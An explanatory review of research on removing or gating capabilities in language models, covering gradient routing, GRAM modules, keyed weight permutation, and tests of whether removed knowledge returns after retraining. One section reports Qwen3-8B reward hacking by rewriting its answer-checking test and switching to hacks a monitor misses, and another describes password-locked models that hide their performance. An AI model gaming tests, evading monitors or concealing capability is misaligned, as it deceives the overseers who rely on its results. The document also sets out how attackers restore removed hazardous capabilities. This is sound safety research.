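Ordinary training works backwards from the model's prediction error, or loss, to calculate a gradient for every weight, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a mask to this step:

change in weight i = −(learning rate) × m_i × (gradient for weight i)

The mask m_i depends on the training text. For a virology paper, it could be 1 for weights in a reserved region and 0 for the others. The whole network would still be used to predict the paper's next word, but only the weights in the reserved region would change in response. The masks used in continual learning, by contrast, switch a neuron off completely.

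Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers, routed the gradients from selected words in these stories to the added neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. A few more training steps on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

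When every forest story was labeled, data filtering was the method most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, both before and after the retraining. Routing also worsened performance on the permitted stories, and routing more data worsened it further.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved region. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, yet "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" ended up among the words most closely aligned with it.

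They also tested a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens such as "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising loss by 1.69 on biology papers related to WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage became selective only after 32 training steps on web text and some retraining on two of the biology papers. Loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The biology increase was almost as large (0.17) when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the loss calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

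### Selective gradient masking

Ordinary text had trained the 0.7B model with the reserved region switched on, so the rest of the network had come to depend on it. Shilov and colleagues avoid this in selective gradient masking, which reserves some feed-forward neurons and attention heads and treats each kind of training text differently:

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
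| Labelled as forbidden | On, and learn | On, but frozen |
| Labelled as permitted | Off | On, and learn |
| No label | On, and learn | On, and learn |

Shilov and colleagues also changed where the mask is applied. They calculate all the gradients normally and then discard those for the frozen weights. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers and lets training on the forbidden text update the weights that carry a layer's output back to the residual stream.

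Their first experiment used a model with 64 million parameters and children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden capability. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much of it reached the rest of the network, they defined

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

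When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%. By this definition, data filtering always has a leakage of 100%, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

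The model was somewhat worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, its English loss was about the same as a filtered model's after 80% of that model's training. This general weakness doesn't explain its poor Spanish, because a filtered model with the same English loss was still better at Spanish.

Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence of absorption. When they ran the trained model with no masks, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved weights than English text did, relative to the size of the weights. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Update size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, and they suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

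### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one label, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less training.

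| Method | Penalty, neighbouring subjects | Penalty, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Gradient masking | 38% | 5% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |

The neighbouring subjects are medicine, chemistry and the environment. The filters improved general knowledge because the freed training time went to more general text. In biology, the penalty was 99% for masking and 95% and 96% for the filters. Masking therefore removed a little more biology than the weak filter but did far more damage to the neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues defend masking by comparing models with equal loss in those subjects. In that comparison, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model.

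They then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. The masked model and the strictly filtered one needed 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. A model treated with RMU after ordinary training needed 50. Some of the masked model's resistance may come from its weaker general knowledge. When they retrained a weakly filtered model that was less fully trained, its recovery curve met the masked model's in the later stages.

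Masking works less well as a switch. With the reserved neurons still in place, the full model had a compute penalty of 85% in biology, so a trusted biologist would have gained little from it. Loosening the masks made the full model much better at biology and still allowed strong removal.

### GRAM: a core and removable modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to give good results with a capability on or off, and to handle several capabilities in one model. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

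h_out = m_1 E_1(h) + m_2 E_2(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where h is the layer's input, E_1 is the core, E_2 to E_N are the modules, and each m_i is 1 or 0. The core is always on, so m_1 = 1. If E_2 holds virology and E_3 cybersecurity, a user cleared only for virology gets m_2 = 1 and m_3 = 0. Attention layers and everything else outside the modules are shared.

Training alternates between two kinds of batch:

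- On general text, the core is on and learns. In some batches, chosen at random, one module is also on and learns.
- On text from a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module are on. The module always learns, but the shared weights learn from only some of the batches.

The first rule trains the core to work whichever modules are on. In an experiment on children's stories without this rule, a module that had never been trained on general text interfered with the core whenever that module was on. If every general batch was run with a module on, the core came to depend on the modules and did badly without them.

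The second rule sets how strictly GRAM confines each subject. Anthropic's plain-language account describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text, but in the main experiments they still learned from 30% or 50% of the restricted batches. This lets the general weights learn what the subject has in common with other text, though they may also learn some of the restricted knowledge.

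### How to read a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each subject throughout training. For any other model, they find the point at which the ordinary model had the same loss:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model took to reach that loss) / (steps in its whole training run)

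Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.6 at step 6,000 and 2.5 at the end. A GRAM model with a virology loss of 2.6 has a compute ratio of 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 on a permitted subject and low on a forbidden one.

In the example, the model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only 4% higher than the ordinary model's. Progress slows late in training, so a small difference in loss can represent thousands of steps, and a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model knows 60% as much virology. As with accuracy, the best target is the score of a data-filtered model. A ratio of zero is unrealistic because most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English.

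In practice, Roland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to about 100 measurements of the ordinary model's loss:

L(s) = A × (s + s_0)^(−α)

where s is the training step, and A, s_0 and α are fitted separately for each subject. The curve can continue past the end of training, so a model that does better than the ordinary one gets a ratio above 1.

### Story topics that switch on and off

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million generated children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. They gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and used the other 44 as general data. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the general data alone and four on the general data plus a single topic each.

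They also tested low-rank adapters, which they trained on the restricted topics after training a base model on general data. A fourth method, MaxEnt, starts with a model trained on everything and trains it to make its predictions on the restricted topics as uncertain as possible. The recovery test fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 story sequences from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after recovery test |
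|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores differed from data filtering's by less than the uncertainty over three training runs. MaxEnt removed less to begin with, and the recovery test restored nearly all of what MaxEnt had removed. The adapters had the lowest scores on removed topics in this table, but their base model was also weaker on general stories.

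The models' stories give some idea of what a ratio of 0.77 means. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside. With the alien module on, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien in his yard. With it off, the story was still coherent, but the boy saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The always-active core is essential. DEMix, an earlier design that gives each subject its own full-sized module and has no shared core, scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics. Each module had to learn basic English on its own from a small share of the data.

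The results depended heavily on how often the shared weights learned from the restricted topics. When they never did, removed topics scored 0.69 and retained topics 0.88. When they always did, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04, and the removed topics reached 0.97 in the recovery test. A developer therefore has to give up some quality for cleared users to get stronger removal for everyone else.

GRAM could also handle more topics. When the number of modules increased from 4 to 20 and the total amount of restricted text stayed the same, scores on general stories and retained topics remained roughly constant. Scores on removed topics rose somewhat, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

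### Four dual-use subjects in one model

The second test used a model with 800 million parameters and real text. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that represented specialised or private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of web text, other code and general scientific papers. Roland and colleagues included the general papers so that a low score on virology would reflect a lack of virology knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with the format of scientific papers.

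GRAM matched data filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, averaged over five configurations (one with every module off and four with a single module on). Filtering needed a separate training run for each configuration, while GRAM needed one run in total. With the virology module on, GRAM reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 gave intermediate levels of the capability without affecting performance on general text.

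In the recovery test, an attacker could train up to 200 times on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, a little over 1% of the amount used in the original training. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test represents an attacker with few resources, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data or computing power would partly restore the subject even in a filtered model.

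Adapters on a filtered base model did about as well as GRAM in all these tests. In a separate comparison of models with 100 million parameters, the training procedure mattered more than whether the removable parts were extra neurons or adapters, which hardly mattered. A developer with accurate labels could therefore get most of the benefit without gradient routing by training on general text first and adding each restricted subject later.

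GRAM's modules worked together better than adapters did. The model scored the same on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, even though all four had never been on together during training. When Roland and colleagues added four adapters together, performance fell in every category. Four modules that can be switched on in any combination give 2⁴ = 16 sets of permissions from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

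### When half the labels are missing

GRAM also had an advantage when labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a randomly chosen half of the training data and trained models with 400 million parameters. With filtering and adapters, they had to treat unlabelled text as general, so about half the restricted material went into the shared weights. With GRAM, they kept the core and every module on for unlabelled text and trained all of them on it.

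With every module off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the restricted subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Filtering, the standard of comparison, had become the weaker method on these subjects because it removes only what the labels identify. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but haven't tested the explanation directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as a hazardous passage inside a harmless article. They list such non-random errors as an open question in their post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They measured the network only with every module off. A developer who planned to switch modules separately would need to know whether the unlabelled virology had gone into the virology module or another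 one.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the method works in larger models, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training data in proportion to model size and kept the restricted text at 1% of the general text. At every size, they retained virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and adapters performed similarly to data filtering throughout, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew.

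Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general English, which the core provides anyway. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when the subject is removed. But the ratio is relative, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger therefore can't infer from a falling ratio that larger models are safer.

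Larger models also resisted recovery better, but this is partly due to the design of the test. The attacker always had half a million tokens, while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so the attack on the largest models was much smaller relative to their training data.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than expected from the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the code combined gradients from several small batches before each update. The earlier code had diluted the modules' training, so the team had compensated by sampling restricted text three or four times as often. They fixed the code for the largest model but kept the extra sampling. In a test at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removed subjects at about 0.7, which supports their explanation. They did only one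 training run at each of the two largest sizes, so chance may also have played a part.

### Deleting a module or switching it for each user

GRAM allows both approaches to removal. A developer can delete the virology module and publish the remaining weights, which amounts to pruning neurons whose function was decided before training. Alternatively, the developer can keep the whole model on its own servers and set m_i according to each user's credentials, which is gating. Recovery tests matter most when the weights are published, because outsiders can then train them.

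Collateral damage matters in both cases, because the module is off for every request from a user without clearance. The 800M model showed almost no damage on general text, but 83% of that text came from the web, so the average could hide a loss in ordinary biology. Shilov and colleagues measured neighbouring subjects separately and found a penalty of 38%. GRAM lets shared weights learn from some of the restricted text and may do better, but Roland and colleagues report no comparable figure.

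The GRAM researchers acknowledge that no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap too much. They measured how well the models predict text, but not whether the models could carry out a task, such as planning an experiment. They also didn't test the effect of post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Those stages change the shared weights and might strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

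### Routing unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to post-training in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can train the model to use hacks the monitor misses. They instead used the monitor to route gradients. They added two sets of neurons, "retain" and "forget", to a trained model. They let only the forget set learn from flagged attempts, let both sets learn from the rest, and deleted the forget set at the end. They also trained the retain set on its own with coding problems that offered no opportunity to hack.

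In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor detected only the crudest kind of cheating. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model switched to another kind and used it in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before one set of neurons was deleted, and almost never afterwards. The share of puzzles it solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one set of neurons was deleted.

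Absorption may not be the reason, because the model may never have learned the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. It found the crude hack early and had little to gain from exploring others. In smaller exploratory experiments, gradients did not separate between the two sets of neurons as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found. Routing can also remove useful ability, because unflagged attempts train both sets, and deleting the forget set removes whatever it learned from them. The experiment shows that a developer can delete a model's tendency to cheat, which is different from removing its ability to cheat.

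### Private experts added to a trained model

Huang and Singh start from a trained model and restrict access only to the capabilities they add. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many alternative feed-forward modules, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. They added 16 private experts to each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained them to use software tools, keeping all the original weights frozen. In those layers, authorised requests use only the private experts, and all other requests use only the original ones.

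Huang and Singh test three claims separately: that unauthorised requests never run a private expert, that training changes only the private experts, and that those experts make the model better at something. The first two held in every check. The third depended on the test:

| Model and test | Public experts | Private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tool calls similar to the training data | 56% | 61% |
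| Qwen, a separate test of tool use | 51% | 72% |
| Qwen, tool use under complex constraints | 15% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tool calls similar to the training data | 9% | 36% |

A perfectly enforced restriction can therefore still withhold very little. On the second test, an unauthorised user still has a model that succeeds half the time, because the original weights already supported tool use. The approach suits a capability that a developer wants to sell or reserve, provided the public model doesn't already have it.

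### Public and private capabilities in one open-weight model

A developer using GRAM has to leave a module out of an open-weight release, so trusted outsiders need a separate file. El Feghali and colleagues avoid this by giving everyone the same weights and using a secret key to rearrange the neurons and attention heads. Rearranging an ordinary model this way would ruin it, so they train the model in both its original and rearranged forms from the start.

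The first stage trains both arrangements on public text. It updates the movable weights only through the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement has to rely on the weights that stay in place. The second stage trains only the movable weights, again through the keyed arrangement, but on private data. A penalty discourages changes to the public arrangement's predictions.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 and 650 million parameters. After private training on Spanish, the larger model improved at Spanish only with the key. After it was trained on instructions, its win rate on an instruction-following test was above 85% with the key and about 15% without it. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and could recite all of them with the key and none without it. Training the keyed arrangement on one step in 20 added about 5% to the compute used in the first stage.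 In a separate comparison, the public arrangement needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

El Feghali and colleagues attacked the smaller model by training its public arrangement on half of the biographies for 100 passes. It still recalled none of the other half. This is a clean test for leaked facts, since nothing in one invented biography helps the model guess another, but it doesn't show how the method would protect a general skill. An attacker could teach the public model Spanish from any Spanish text, and they did not test whether that model would learn Spanish faster than one with no hidden Spanish.

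Even with 90% of the key's swaps, the model recalled almost none of the biographies. However, private training leaves traces in the size of the movable weights, which a simple detector could use to partly identify those weights. Finding them narrows the search for the key but doesn't reveal how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues give no cryptographic proof of security and haven't tested an attack that combines these traces with a systematic search for the key.

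## Whether a removed capability comes back

A model that scores low on the forbidden task may still relearn it quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, with Korean as the forbidden capability, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean text, the originally bilingual model learned Korean much faster. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were forbidden, gave the same result.

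As a control, a new network with random starting weights was trained to copy the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The other copy learned Korean faster, even though it had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same way, so it must have kept something useful in its weights.

### How a recovery test works

A recovery test trains the model a little further and measures how much of the removed task returns. The training budget has to be small and fixed, because enough data and computing power could teach the task to almost any model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses the same small budget for every model it compares. Its results rank the models at that budget but don't show how much of the task a stronger attempt would recover.

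A test can also be too weak to be informative. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports one training setting that restored nothing in any model, and treats this as a failure of the test. Lee, Foote and colleagues guarded against this problem by trying several settings and reporting the one that restored the most.

Researchers also need test questions whose answers aren't in the retraining data, and a comparison model that never had the capability. Suppose a pruned model needs 100 training steps to return to 60% accuracy. If the comparison model needs 5,000 steps to reach that accuracy, the pruned model still had most of the capability. If the comparison model also needs 100, the removal was about as good as it could be. But training a comparison model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and researchers edit trained models mainly to avoid that.

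### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided the need for a comparison model by using facts that give no clues to each other, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After removing all of these facts, they retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Any held-out answers that return must therefore still have been in the weights.

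They tested three fine-tuning methods, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent that protects the retain set, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy of the edited model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method, at settings that cost no more than 5% of accuracy on the retain set. Stronger removal didn't solve the problem. When they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of the dates.

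The recovery rate isn't adjusted for chance, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 60%, a model that guessed and scored 25% would still have a recovery rate of 42%. At a rate of 88%, accuracy would be about 53%, and the model would have regained 79% of the original margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

Two checks with invented birthdays support the method. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others, so the retraining taught it little about them. In the second, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the method could detect knowledge still in the model.

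The removal methods did better on facts that the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate on birthdays learned this way was below 35%, close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how robust a method would be on knowledge from the original training.

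Failing to recover the held-out facts doesn't prove they are gone. A model might store each fact in a different place, so that recovering some would not recover the rest. The design also can't be used to test a skill such as programming, because learning one part of it helps with the others. For most of the capabilities that developers want to remove, researchers still need a model that never had them.

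### What later tests found

The main objection to recovery tests is that they may teach the material again. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the model Phi-1.5 on questions from a widely used benchmark about fictional authors, who were invented after the model's release. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other fictional authors, though facts about one author shouldn't reveal facts about another. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, so some of the apparent recovery on this benchmark could be new learning.

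New learning can't explain every case in which a removed capability comes back. Feng and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the unlearning method RMU lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on a handful of permitted examples raised it to 62.4%, though so few examples could not have contained the answers to more than 1,200 questions.

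How much of a removed capability returns depends on the text used for retraining. *BLUR* reports that retraining on even barely relevant text brought back some of the forgotten answers, and closely related text brought back more. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, some models seemed robust after retraining on permitted text alone, but most of the forgotten content returned when the retraining also included forbidden text. A test that uses only harmless text can therefore miss much of what an attacker with the right documents could restore.

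Some newer methods have made recovery harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to compare models that had the same accuracy before retraining, since a model that starts lower has more room to improve. Models recovered less with the paper's method than without it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports particularly little recovery. After 200 steps of retraining on two of five forgotten topics, its model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps it answered 9. But retraining can still reverse some of the forgetting even when a method first appears to succeed, as with one described in *BLADE* (2026) that left almost no trace of the forgotten facts in the model's answers. In a harder recovery test of LOCUS, Das and Roy found that biology accuracy rose to 58.4%, compared with 64.5% after gradient ascent.

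Models that never learned the subject resist retraining for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues report that their 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on filtered data, substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They cite studies in which several hundred steps or fewer undid safeguards added after training. In smaller recovery tests, GRAM and selective gradient masking were nearly as resistant as data filtering.

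### Pruned concepts that return in other neurons

Most of this evidence concerns fine-tuning methods, and neither Pochinkov and Schoots nor Siam and colleagues retrained a model after deleting its target neurons. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, by Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), comes closest to testing whether a capability removed by selective pruning comes back.

They used models that mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the original task. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and DistilGPT2 has 82 million.

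| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 passes through the training data | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 passes | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained almost all of the lost ability in two passes over the training data, with half its neurons removed. The original models had learned the task in three passes, apparently on the same labelled sentences, so two passes is not clearly faster than learning from scratch. Lo and colleagues did not compare the result with a pruned model that had never learned the task. Their experiment shows that the remaining neurons can learn the task, but not that they had kept any of the old ability.

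The pruning wasn't selective either. In DistilBERT, F1 fell by about 95% on place names and by 96% on all names together. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the supposed place-name neurons, which casts doubt on the ranking used to identify them.

Lo and colleagues also traced where the concept went. Before pruning, 22% of the neurons in DistilBERT's last layer ranked as strongly tied to place names, and after retraining 9% of the surviving ones did. In the fourth of its six layers, the share rose from 14% to 20%. Some of this shift may come from the measure, which ranks neurons against each other, so removing the top half moves others up. Changes in individual neurons are more direct evidence. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Neurons that took up the concept tended to have represented something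 similar before.

A developer therefore can't check for recovery by confirming that the deleted neurons are still zero. A second round of pruning could also cause more collateral damage than the first, because the concept now shares neurons with other material. Lo and colleagues saw a more even spread in GPT-2. They describe it as having 1.5 billion parameters, but their results cover 12 layers, which matches the 124-million-parameter version. So all three models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may recover differently.

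### Suppressing only the first step of a task

Some capabilities return without any training. Singh and Kurmi (2026), in *Selective Capability Unlearning in End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, studied models that turn a spoken request into an intent and a set of slots. For "wake me at seven", the intent might be to set an alarm, and the slot would hold the time. The model writes the intent first and then the slots, so the probability of a complete answer is

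P(intent | speech) × P(slots | intent, speech)

Suppressing an intent lowers the probability that the model produces it, but can leave unchanged the probability that the model fills in the slots once the intent is present. In an invented example, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, so the model completes the task with probability 0.855. If suppression cuts the first probability to 0.01, the model almost never completes the task, and the removal looks successful. But if someone writes the intent into the start of the model's answer, the model still fills in the slots with probability 0.90.

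Singh and Kurmi call this capability persistence. Their remedy finds and weakens the directions in the model's internal state that tie the slots to the intent. It substantially reduced recovery when the intent was supplied, while preserving the other functions. Capability persistence could affect any method that mainly stops a model from starting a task. An operator can prevent users from writing the beginning of the model's answer, but cannot stop someone who runs their own copy.

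### Who holds the weights

A model can also learn to gate a capability itself, without a separate mask. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations without the password usually restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Restoring performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, and poor demonstrations restored less. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even those with different passwords. Toy networks that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small.

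For a person who can only send requests, a correctly closed gate and a deletion of the same neurons have the same effect. They differ for someone who has the weights:

| What the developer did | What someone with the weights needs to restore the capability |
|---|---|
| Gated it and published all the weights | Control of the gate, and no training |
| Trained a password lock | Usually a few good demonstrations |
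| Pruned its neurons | Further training, in an amount that no one has measured well for large models |
| Deleted a module reserved for it during training | About as much training as a filtered model, in small tests |
| Filtered the data | Enough training to teach the subject |

Gating leaves the capability in the weights, so it protects only while the operator controls them. Some operators let customers fine-tune a hosted model. If the gated neurons stay off and frozen during that training, a customer may be able to rebuild the capability in the remaining neurons, as with a pruned model. Gated hosted models therefore still need recovery tests.

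Publishing a pruned model is also irreversible because no one can recall the copies, so the pruning has to withstand recovery techniques that don't exist yet. By contrast, an operator who discovers a way around a gate can fix the gate for everyone.

### The value of a higher recovery cost

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require complete removal, since making information hard enough to reach could suffice. Restoring a capability takes suitable text, computing power and some skill, and many people who would misuse a chatbot lack at least one of these. On this view, a method that raises the amount of text needed from a handful of examples to hundreds of millions of tokens is worthwhile, even though a determined attacker could still succeed.

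Making a removed capability harder to restore stops helping once an attacker would find it easier to teach the subject to a different model that never had the capability. If the original model is published, only one person may need to do the work of restoring it, because they can publish the restored version for everyone else to use. Extra difficulty therefore does more to stop many unskilled individuals acting alone than to stop one capable group that shares its results. It also helps little when the attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested, including data filtering, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the knowledge in the prompt.

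Developers can pay for some of this resistance with computing power. Lee, Foote and colleagues first suppressed a capability by fine-tuning and then trained a new network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The copy learned what the outputs expressed and little of what the weights still hid, so it relearned the forbidden task much more slowly. A cheaper version starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of a new network:

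new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

Here β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. The damaged network is then repaired by training it to copy the suppressed model's outputs. At its strongest, this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computing power as that retraining.

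The same procedure could in principle follow selective pruning, since it needs only the outputs of a model that no longer performs the task. But its success depended on the quality of the model being copied. In the arithmetic experiment, copying worked less well after RMU, which left 62% accuracy on the permitted problems, than after MaxEnt, which left 80%. It would probably also work poorly if pruning had badly damaged the model's other abilities.
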